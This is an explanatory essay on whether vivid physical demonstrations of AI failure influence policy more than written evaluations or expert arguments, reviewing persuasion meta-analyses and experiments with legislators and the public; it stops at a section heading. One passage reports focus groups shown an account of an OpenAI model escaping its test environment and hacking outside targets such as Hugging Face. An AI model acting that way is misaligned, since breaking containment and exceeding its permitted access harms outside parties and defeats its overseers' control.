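# Do vivid physical demonstrations move AI policy more than abstract risk arguments?

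## What counts as a vivid demonstration, and as a change in policy

People who want governments to act on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what persuades officials. Some stage or publicise failures that an audience can see and feel, while others publish test results or explain their concerns in open letters and testimony. Each approach has supporters who credit it with changes in law. The evidence for such claims comes from persuasion experiments, research on disasters and legislation, and the histories of particular AI rules.

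Suppose a campaign group films a driverless car running into a child-sized dummy, and a regulator publishes a table of driverless-car crashes per million miles. The film shows one collision, which the group arranged, so a viewer cannot learn from it how often the car crashes on real streets. The table gives that rate but does not show a crash happening. If a legislature then tightens its rules on driverless cars, it is hard to know which of the two made the difference, or whether either did. The answer depends on what the film has that the table lacks, and on what counts as a change in policy.

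### Vivid and physical are different properties

The usual definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who asked in 1980 why vivid information sways people's judgements more than pallid information that is better evidence. They defined information as vivid if it engages the emotions, is concrete enough to call up images, and is close to the audience in time, in space or through the senses (Myers 2009, *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies*). Each of these qualities could add to the effect separately, although Myers notes that they usually occur together. Nisbett and Ross relied largely on anecdote and casual observation, and later experiments testing their claim have had mixed results.

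The dummy film has all three parts. It shows what looks like a child in danger, the car and the street are specific, and the viewer sees the impact. Closeness also depends on the viewer. A film from a local street is closer to a city's voters than the same film from another country.

A physical demonstration shows a machine or object failing as it acts in the real world, either live or on film, so the dummy film is both physical and vivid. A phone call in which software imitates a daughter's voice and begs for money is vivid because it is specific, frightening and close, but it is digital because no machine moves. A bench test can be physical but dull, as when engineers find that a car's sensor places a wall forty centimetres too far away. A table of a chatbot's scores on programming problems is neither physical nor vivid.

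Real events can be harder to classify. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant, and part of its fuel melted. The accident was physical and alarming, but the political scientist Thomas Birkland points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Supporters of nuclear power could therefore present it as a success for the plant's backup systems. Visible harm would have made that argument much harder to sustain.

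A vivid warning doesn't have to be a real event, either. *Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 forum post, argues that governments can act on AI without a catastrophe first. One commenter replied that most people change their beliefs only after something visceral, but that this could be a well-grounded scenario in text, video or a game.

### Four kinds of input

A staged demonstration is a failure that someone arranges to show others. An incident is an unstaged failure in ordinary use or testing. A written evaluation is a report of an AI system's test results. An expert argument is a case for concern that rests on reasoning and authority, such as an open letter or testimony to a committee.

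A staged failure is easier to dismiss than an accidental one. The organiser of a staged test chooses the road, the speed and the lighting, so a manufacturer can reply that the conditions were unfair. That reply is much weaker after a crash on a public street. But the organiser of a test can also choose when to run it and who watches, and can repeat it.

Existing definitions of an "AI incident" are based on harm instead. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, covers situations in which AI systems caused or very nearly caused real-world harm. The AIAAIC Repository, another archive, also includes events that could cause harm, while recent regulation tends to define narrower categories. The definition used determines which events people monitor, report and investigate. Under the AI Incident Database's definition, a car that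 hits a dummy on a closed track has probably not caused an incident, since nobody was in danger, but a near miss with a child would qualify even if no camera recorded it.

If a model misbehaves during a routine laboratory safety check, the misbehaviour is an incident, and the published report is a written evaluation. A test that researchers design to help policymakers grasp the danger is a staged demonstration, even if the only record of it is text. The same failure can also reach officials by several routes, first as news, then in a technical report, and later as an example in testimony.

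Expert argument has moved governments in at least one famous case, which *Warning shots a theory* cites as support. Governments understood the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. The example is a weaker guide to regulation than it looks, because governments responded to the argument by building the bomb. The disarmament talks that the post mentions came after the Second World War, when two cities had already been destroyed.

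### Four kinds of outcome

Public concern is how worried survey respondents say they are about a problem. Press coverage is the amount and prominence of reporting on it. The agenda is the set of problems that officials are working on. A binding rule is a law, regulation or order that an authority can enforce, so voluntary company pledges and bills that have not yet passed do not count.

Researchers measure these separately, though advocates often treat movement in one as movement in all of them. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) studied how outbreaks of infectious disease affected American politics between 1995 and 2020. They measured press coverage by counting stories in the *New York Times*, and the agenda by counting entries in the *Congressional Record*, which documents what members say on the floor of Congress.

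According to *Best practices already exist*, a forum post on AI safety policy, 39 members of Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) or the loss of human control over AI by mid-2026. A count like this is weak evidence that the subject is getting onto the agenda, because a member can mention it in a speech and do no further work on it.

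Whether public concern shapes the policy agenda is also uncertain. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research on whether attention to AI on social media affects what Congress pays attention to. In that research, the public led policymakers on AI in general, but the influence held only when people discussed the economic side of AI. Discussion of its ethical implications had no such effect, although policymakers were paying more attention to ethics over the period.

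A problem can reach the agenda without leading to a binding rule. Signé draws on political scientists who distinguish an "agenda window", in which a problem meets a proposal, from a later "decision window", in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether the proposal becomes law. DeLeo and colleagues observe that American school shootings take up space on the agenda but do not often lead to policy change. They also warn that many laws that follow a disaster do little more than send extra money to existing programmes. Even a new law may therefore be a poor sign of influence, and it helps to check whether it addresses the failure that people saw.

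### Focusing events and Kingdon's three streams

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Birkland narrowed it in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. Under Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues reproduce, the event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. That harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

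Air crashes become focusing events more readily than road crashes because their deaths are concentrated. This is so even though flying is safer than driving. An air crash kills many people at once in one place, while road deaths are spread across a country and a year, and adding them up in a table doesn't tie them to a single time or place.

A staged demonstration is not a focusing event as Birkland defines the term. He uses it mainly for unexpected events outside the main actors' control, which excludes anything they plan for advantage, such as a protest rally. Kingdon's original, looser account covered crises and disasters, but also a powerful symbol that catches on and a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland would drop the last two because neither has a clear time and place, but they describe fairly well how a staged demonstration might work. A film can become a symbol, and a private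 showing gives an official a memorable experience. Kingdon thought that symbols mostly reinforce something people already sense. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for rising medical costs when people were already uneasy about them.

Attention is only one part of Kingdon's model, which describes three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, a focusing event, feedback on existing programmes, or statistics such as crash rates can lead people to see a condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists develop and refine proposals, often before anyone else is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood. A "policy window" opens when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political moment coincide. Usually a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and effort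 in a favoured proposal, has to bring the three together.

The United States responded quickly to the attacks of September 11, 2001, in good part because proposals were already in the policy stream. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, and many of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years, according to Birkland. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in a day, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, as Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recounts. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

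A demonstration acts mainly on the problem stream, the issues policymakers think need attention. Even if it convinces every member of a committee, it may not change policy if nobody has drafted a workable rule. A mediocre demonstration may appear to succeed because a bill was already waiting. Counting demonstrations and laws will not show how much the outcome depended on the demonstration and how much on whether a proposal was ready.

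### Four checks on a claim of influence

Four questions help to test a claim that a demonstration changed policy.

1. Did the change come after the demonstration? This is the easiest check to pass and the least informative. Birkland looked for the effects of disasters in the two years that followed them. Over a longer period, more and more unrelated causes could explain the same change.

2. Do documents or participants credit the demonstration? Hearing transcripts, staff memos and the text of a rule are useful here. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 American federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, and found that the events and statistics in them were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical. Few concerned social or ethical harm. Silence in the documents counts against a claim of influence without ruling it out. Credit needs care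 as well, since a politician may mention a striking film because it improves a speech, and its makers have an obvious interest in agreeing.

3. Was the policy already under way? Many people believe that Three Mile Island ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. Birkland cites research that dates the collapse of the industry's political support to 1974, five years before the accident. An event can still speed up a change that has begun, or break a deadlock, but that is a smaller claim than having caused it.

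4. Did a similar case without a vivid display end differently? If a comparable government adopted the same rule with nothing to watch, the display was probably not necessary. The reverse comparison helps too. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 revived debates about nuclear power in several countries, which drew different conclusions from the same event. Close matches are rare, so this check will often give the least certain answer.

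An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A pedestrians' group films a delivery robot rolling over a mannequin at a mock kerb and releases the film in March. In September the city council passes an ordinance that caps the robots' speed and requires a remote stop button. The group announces that its film got the robots regulated.

The ordinance came six months after the film, which is consistent with the film having influenced it. The documents suggest that the film influenced the stop button more than the speed cap. A staff memo from April cites the film in recommending the stop button, but cites hospital injury records to justify the speed cap. A committee draft from January already contained the cap but no stop button, so part of the policy was under way before anyone saw the film. A neighbouring city with the same robots and a similar draft, but no film of its own, passed a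 speed cap in August without a stop button.

On this evidence, the film probably led to the stop button. It did not lead to the cap, and there is no sign that it hastened the vote, since the neighbouring city voted first. Even the finding about the button could be wrong. The robots' manufacturer might be a large employer in the neighbouring city and have lobbied against the button, in which case the button's absence there would be weak evidence of the film's effect. Or councillors in both cities might have watched the film online, in which case the comparison would not be between a city that saw it and one that did not.

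## Persuasion experiments on vivid messages

Even a careful history of the delivery robot's film cannot rule out other explanations, because other things in the city changed between March and September. Researchers can rule out most of these with an experiment, in which they randomly assign people to a vivid or a plain version of the same message and compare what the two groups think or intend to do. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with messages about health and consumer products and only recently with messages about AI.

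### A popular belief and its early tests

Kisielius and Sternthal noted in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984) that marketers commonly believed vividness makes a message more persuasive. Nisbett and Ross offered a plausible theory of why it would, arguing that people remember vivid information more easily, so it is more likely to come to mind when they form a judgement.

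In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed more than a dozen experiments and found little sign that vivid messages are more persuasive. According to Myers's summary of the review, concrete wording had no consistent advantage over dull wording. Pictures added nothing to an equivalent text, and videotape did no better than speech or print. Personal contact was no more persuasive than second-hand experience. Only case histories, which describe what happened to one person, seemed to persuade people more, and those experiments were open to other explanations.

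Taylor and Thompson suspected that laboratory conditions masked the effect of vividness. People in a laboratory have little else to look at, so they attend to a dull message as well as to a lively one. Elsewhere, a vivid message might attract more attention. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested this by presenting a message as if it were incidental to the session. The vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive than the plain one. Its colourful language and metaphors seemed to get in the way of the argument.

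In 1988 Collins, Taylor and colleagues offered a reason why people still believe that vivid messages persuade. They gave people a message in either colourful or plain language and asked how persuasive it was and how much it had influenced their own opinions. Colourful language raised the ratings of persuasiveness but had no effect on reported influence. People seem to assume that vivid messages work and rate them accordingly. A legislator who says that a film shook the whole committee may be making the same assumption, so a legislator's explanation of a change in their own vote is better evidence.

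### The average across 43 experiments

The most thorough study of the question is Blondé and Girandola's (2016) meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, which pooled the results of 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants in all. They measured the effect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual answers). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

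Vivid messages had an advantage of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions, such as a stated plan to stop smoking. When Blondé and Girandola removed the few experiments with extreme results, the advantage fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They consider the finding reliable because the advantage stayed above zero in every such check. That is reasonable, but nearly half of the effect came from those few experiments.

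Even the lower figures may be slightly too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, and those are the ones most likely to have found no effect. The results they included were also lopsided in a way that can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. A formal test for this bias narrowly missed statistical significance, and Blondé and Girandola judged the bias unlikely.

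The results varied widely between experiments, and Blondé and Girandola looked for conditions that might explain why. Vividness worked better where people remembered more of the message or had favourable thoughts about it. These two findings rest on eight experiments or fewer. A better-supported finding, from 26 experiments, is that vividness changed attitudes more on positive topics, such as an attractive product, than on negative ones, such as a disease. Warnings about AI are negative, so the overall average may overstate how much vividness helps them. The topic made no clear difference to the effect on intentions, but personal testimony changed intentions more than other ways of making a message vivid.

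### Detail that fits the argument

The results may be mixed because some vivid details help an argument and others distract from it. Smith and Shaffer tested this in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000), using three versions of a text on smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version stated that alcohol slows reactions and so makes an accident more likely. The second described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", which fits the point about danger. The third described reactions slowed "to a snail's pace", an equally vivid image that has little to do with danger.

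The 45 students then tried to recall the arguments. Those who had read the version with fitting images remembered 6.5 on average. Readers of the other two versions remembered 4.2, so the snail did not improve recall.

In a second experiment, Smith and Shaffer measured attitudes among 288 students. Their message was that airlines should not publicise every terrorist threat, and they wrote it with either strong arguments or deliberately weak ones, such as that panicked passengers might soil the airport carpet. If people are thinking about a message, strong arguments should persuade them much more than weak ones. The difference was 2.6 points on a nine-point scale with fitting images, 2.1 with plain text and 1.2 with images that worked against the message. An example of the last kind was calling terrorists "foaming martyrs", which would make most passengers want to hear about the threat.

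The images mattered only for students who did not much enjoy thinking hard. Other students could tell strong arguments from weak ones whichever version they read. Images that fit the message did little for weak arguments, which suggests that vivid detail mainly helps people notice strong ones.

By this reasoning, a film of a car hitting a child-sized dummy should help an argument for testing how well cars detect pedestrians much more than an argument about who owns the data that cars collect. The support for this idea is still thin. Blondé and Girandola found no evidence that fit explained the differences among the experiments they analyzed. Their check was cruder than a purpose-built experiment, since one person had to classify each study from its published description.

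### Stories and statistics

Many staged demonstrations come with a story, and health researchers have often tested how well stories persuade. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies, with 9,330 participants, that compared a story with a non-narrative message. Stories had an average advantage of r = 0.063, or d = 0.12. Here r is a correlation, which is roughly half of d when effects are small.

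Stories on audio or video had a statistically significant effect (r = 0.086) and printed stories did not (r = 0.048), but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Printed stories of 400 words or more did about as well as the average story. Stories had no effect when used to persuade people to give up smoking or drinking, but they did better at encouraging people to take precautions or get a check-up.

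Experiments that compare stories with statistics are the closest match to the choice between a film and a table of crash rates. Which persuades more seems to depend on what the researcher measures. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found something similar for environmental messages. Stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, and video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when they described the audience's own area. Local statistics are somewhat vivid themselves because they describe something close to the audience.

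Ma and Nan (2025) examined 30 systematic reviews in *The persuasive effects of narratives* and concluded that stories have an overall advantage, but that the evidence is mixed when they are compared with statistics. This research gives an advocate who can both show a crash and cite the crash rate no strong reason to drop either.

### Fear and pictures

Most demonstrations of AI failure are meant to alarm. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), the largest meta-analysis of frightening messages, pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people. The messages had a small to medium effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (d = 0.29). The effect was larger when the messages also told people that they could take a recommended step and that it would help.

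That average partly reflects the benefit of sending any message at all, because some comparison groups received none. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) left the study out of its review for this reason. It used a narrower analysis comparing strong threats with weak ones, in which the stronger threat had an advantage of only r = 0.10. Describing the recommended action as effective, or as something the audience can manage, had about twice that effect. For a campaign, the equivalent of the recommended action would be a specific rule that a legislature could pass, although nobody in these experiments was deciding on one.

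The best evidence on frightening pictures comes from cigarette packets. In *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs* (2020), Noar, Rohde and colleagues pooled 57 studies from 13 countries, with 42,854 participants, that compared picture warnings with text alone. Pictures made people much more afraid (d = 0.89) and made them think much more about the risks (d = 1.27, from only five studies), but barely changed how likely people thought they were to fall ill (d = 0.03).

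Yet the pictures seem to change behaviour. Noar and colleagues cite a trial in which 2,149 smokers carried packets with either pictures or text for four weeks, and those with pictures were more likely to try to quit. A vivid display can therefore prompt action without changing how likely people think the harm is. A poll that asks voters how likely an AI disaster is could miss such an effect. A frightened audience also hasn't necessarily revised its estimate of the risk.

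Cigarette warnings are only partly comparable to a campaign film. A pack-a-day smoker may see the warning some 7,300 times a year, often when reaching for a cigarette, and can act on it alone, whereas a legislator may see a film once and needs a majority to act. Emotional messages can also be vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2012, after the tobacco industry sued, a federal appeals court ruled against the picture warnings proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration, and the emotive nature of some images was among its concerns.

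### One named victim

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one named, pictured person than to a large number of people described by statistics. In the best-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid people five dollars for filling in a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to remove much of the story's effect on donations.

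Later evidence has been much weaker. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with a larger sample in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and did not find the effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average effect of r = 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero, across 41 comparisons with 15,967 participants. The average effect was about twice as large in ten American comparisons that included a picture of the victim.

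A real victim may still matter a lot in politics, for reasons a donation experiment cannot test. A bereaved parent can testify at hearings for years, and a politician can find it harder to refuse that parent in person than in writing.

### A robot in the room

Almost all of this research concerns words, pictures and film. The nearest evidence on physical demonstrations comes from experiments that compare a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen. Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments on robots and virtual characters in *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015). People generally found a robot more persuasive and viewed it more favourably when it was physically present than when it was on a screen. Li counted the results in each direction but did not calculate an average effect size.

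In one such experiment, Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had a robot ask people to throw a pile of books into a bin. People were more willing to do this when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on live video.

The robot in these studies either tried to persuade the participant or worked alongside them, whereas in a staged demonstration it is the evidence from which a person draws a conclusion. Being near a machine may make people more willing to do what it asks without making them more willing to regulate it. Taylor and Thompson found that personal contact had no inherent advantage, which is another reason not to assume that a live failure will persuade people more than a good film of one. None of these reviews includes the experiment that would settle this, which would compare how officials respond to the same failure shown live, on video or in a written report.

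### What a small effect means in people

Suppose 1,000 people watch a film arguing for a new rule on driverless cars, another 1,000 read the same argument in plain text, and half of the 2,000 then support the rule. If the film's advantage is r = 0.06, close to the average for stories, 530 viewers and 470 readers support the rule, a difference of six percentage points. At r = 0.10, 550 viewers and 450 readers support it, a difference of ten points.

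The gap between viewers and readers shrinks when very few or nearly all participants support the rule. For two groups of equal size, it is 2r × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of all participants who support the rule. If p is 10%, an r of 0.06 means that about 12% of viewers and 8% of readers support the rule, and an r of 0.10 means that 13% and 7% do. Most experiments record opinions on a scale rather than as yes or no. Counting everyone above the middle of the scale as a supporter gives gaps of about five percentage points for an r of 0.06 and eight for an r of 0.10.

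O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that such figures compare one message with another, not with no message. If the film and the text both persuade most of their audience, the difference between them will be small even though each works well, but a small difference can still decide a close vote.

### Why the better method can lose

O'Keefe and Hoeken used 1,149 studies to calculate *prediction intervals* for 30 choices that a persuader might face. A 95% prediction interval is the range in which the effect of a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time, whereas a confidence interval is the range in which the average effect probably lies. If the prediction interval includes negative numbers, the method that is better on average may do worse the next time a campaigner uses it.

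| Choice (the first option is better on average) | Comparisons | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid or plain message | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong or weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Story or no story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Text with pictures or text alone | 20 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Identifiable victim or not | 41 | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
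| Statistics or story as evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The vividness figures come from Blondé and Girandola's experiments on attitudes. If the effects follow a bell curve, the interval implies that the plain message would work better than the vivid one about one time in six. A weak threat would work better than a strong one about one time in three.

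Only two of the 30 intervals lay entirely above zero. One was for a sales technique that confuses the listener with an odd phrase before making the offer, and the other was for giving more evidence. Giving more evidence also had a larger average effect than vividness, but this comparison is indirect because the two figures come from different sets of experiments, and the ones on evidence date from the 1980s or earlier. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that audiences ignore evidence and respond only to what they can see.

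When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at particular audiences or types of message, the average effects hardly grew and the intervals stayed wide. They allow that researchers may not yet have tested the conditions that matter most. They also found no direct evidence on how persuasive features combine, so a campaigner making a film with a story, a victim and a strong threat cannot add their separate effects together.

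### From students to legislators

Students made up about four-fifths of the samples in Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis. Legislators are older, have staff to check claims, and hear from opposing lobbyists. Vividness had a larger effect on intentions in studies with older participants, but that pattern is based on six studies.

Every study that Shen and colleagues pooled used a single exposure, whereas a successful film may appear on the news for a week. Repetition could strengthen or weaken its effect. Experimenters also guarantee an audience for both versions of a message, so their experiments cannot detect a difference in reach. Outside the laboratory, a film of a crash might reach millions of people while a few hundred read the table of crash rates.

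These meta-analyses measured attitudes, intentions and sometimes personal behaviour, such as attending a screening. None measured changes to the policy agenda or to laws.

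## Experiments with AI messages on legislators and the public

At least one experiment has tested AI messages on lawmakers. In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, working with a non-partisan think tank, emailed all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. The emails linked to a story or fact sheet about AI and invited the legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, who clicked to register and who attended.

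### Stories and expert information for legislators

Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and randomly assigned them to legislators. Some legislators received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one with a competition frame, about economics and geopolitics, and one with an ethics frame, about social harm. The competition story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

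Stories raised legislators' engagement by 30% compared with the control group, and expert information was equally effective. The frame made no difference, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

Schiff and Schiff's public summary does not give click, registration or attendance rates for each group, or any margins of error, so the 30% figure is hard to interpret. If each type of email went to a third of the legislators, about 2,400 people, and 5% of the control group engaged, then 6.5% of those who received a story engaged. That is a gap of 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If only 2% of the control group engaged, the gap would be 0.6 points and could easily be due to chance. The finding that stories and expert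 information did equally well would also be imprecise. If both groups engaged at a rate of 6.5%, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 1.4 points, nearly as large as the 1.5-point effect of sending a story.

The result is still evidence against the common assumption that legislators facing a technical subject mainly want technical information. Schiff and Schiff call the stories persuasive, but they measured interest, not whether legislators changed their minds. A legislator can attend a webinar and still vote against AI bills. Some of the clicks may also have come from aides. The experiment took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when many legislators had probably thought little about AI.

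The story and the expert information were both text, and nobody saw a system fail, so the experiment did not test demonstrations either. There seems to be no experiment in which researchers randomly assigned officials to watch a physical demonstration of AI, so its effect on them has to be inferred from individual cases and from experiments on the public.

### Personal experience of an algorithm

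If experiencing the effects of AI matters more than reading about them, people whom an algorithm has treated badly should become warier of algorithms in government. Researchers tested this in a 2023 field experiment with about 1,500 American workers hired through Amazon's online labour market. Either an algorithm or a staff member assigned each worker a task paying three dollars or one dollar. Both tasks involved the same work, which was to classify eight expert comments that were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion.

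Workers under the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. But when researchers posing as a different employer surveyed them several days later, they were no more or less willing to let algorithms make public decisions. This included those the algorithm had refused the better-paid task.

Reading favourable comments made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and reading critical ones made them 8 points less likely. The comments hardly changed views on using AI in parole decisions.

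Losing two dollars is much less alarming than a crash. But the workers clearly noticed how the algorithm had treated them and did not connect it with public policy. People who watch a demonstration may also need someone to tell them which rule it supports.

### Articles and videos about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, has tested published articles and videos about AI. For its first study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (December 2022), Georgiadis asked 500 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they saw one article or video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 points.

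The videos and articles differed in their speakers, arguments and length as well as their format, so this result may not mean that people respond more to what they can see. A commenter on Otto's forum summary of the study pointed out that most of the successful CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, and suspected that his smooth delivery explained the video's success.

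In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. This time an article raised the average extinction estimate most, by 11 points. It was an essay in *Time* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting down advanced AI development. A CNN video of the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the estimate by 9 points, and another *Time* article raised it by about 4. The gap between the two articles was about 7 points, compared with 2 between Yudkowsky's essay and the video, so an item's argument may have mattered more than its format. But only 50 people saw each item, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

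Neither study had a control group. When participants answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article, they can guess which answer the researchers expect. The participants also differed from the general public. The Observatory recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and a commenter on the forum summary noted that 74% of Prolific's American participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

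A fairer test of video would present the same content in both forms. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) did this with messages about international relations, and the AI-generated video did not produce the strongest emotional response. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered trial of videos about AI and jobs, with a planned sample of 1,500. All its participants watch a video, so it cannot show whether video works better than another format. No experiment appears to have compared film of an AI failure with a written account of the same failure.

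### Victims, incidents and fear

The most direct test of vividness in messages about AI used only text. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but the single-victim versions raised it more.

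Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis these ratings accounted for the difference in concern. Most recent research on identifiable victims would predict a less favourable result, although Ward and colleagues do not give the size of the difference in their summary. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI system. It was the only story not taken from a news report, so an invented case can work as well as a real one, at least among people who read it for a survey.

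A real incident seemed to matter more in focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script about AI risk. In July the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

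For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as implausible.

This is the closest comparison so far between an incident and an expert argument, and the incident worked better. People found it alarming without seeing a machine or a film, since it was a digital incident they learned about from a script. The comparison is loose, though, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction. It had no control group and does not report how many people took part.

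*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or no article. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers rating the risk of an AI catastrophe that could end humanity as extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. It also increased support the most for a proposed six-month pause in AI development, although fear can raise perceived risk without being the best way to win support for a rule.

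All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, although the differences among the three could be due to chance. Its readers also thought regulation more likely to work and found the article more credible. This fits the earlier finding that frightening messages do better when they offer an effective remedy. Johanna cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and because each tone had only one article, some other feature of the writing could explain the results.

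Lively wording alone seems to do little. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans articles that described AI systems either in human terms, such as saying they "think", or in plain technical terms. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. After reading three articles on catastrophic risk, a separate group of 97 people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether humans could lose control of AI did not clearly change.

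### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

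The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | First experiment to measure it | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
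| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Only one result supports the critics, the drop of 0.42 in the expected impact of present harms, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the repeat. In every group, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to do so.

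The experiments measured what individuals think after a few minutes of reading, which leaves open how extinction warnings affect institutional agendas and funding. Governments and funders have limited staff and money, so the warnings could still displace other work there even if they don't make individuals worry less about other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the study.

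### The case for near and personal harms

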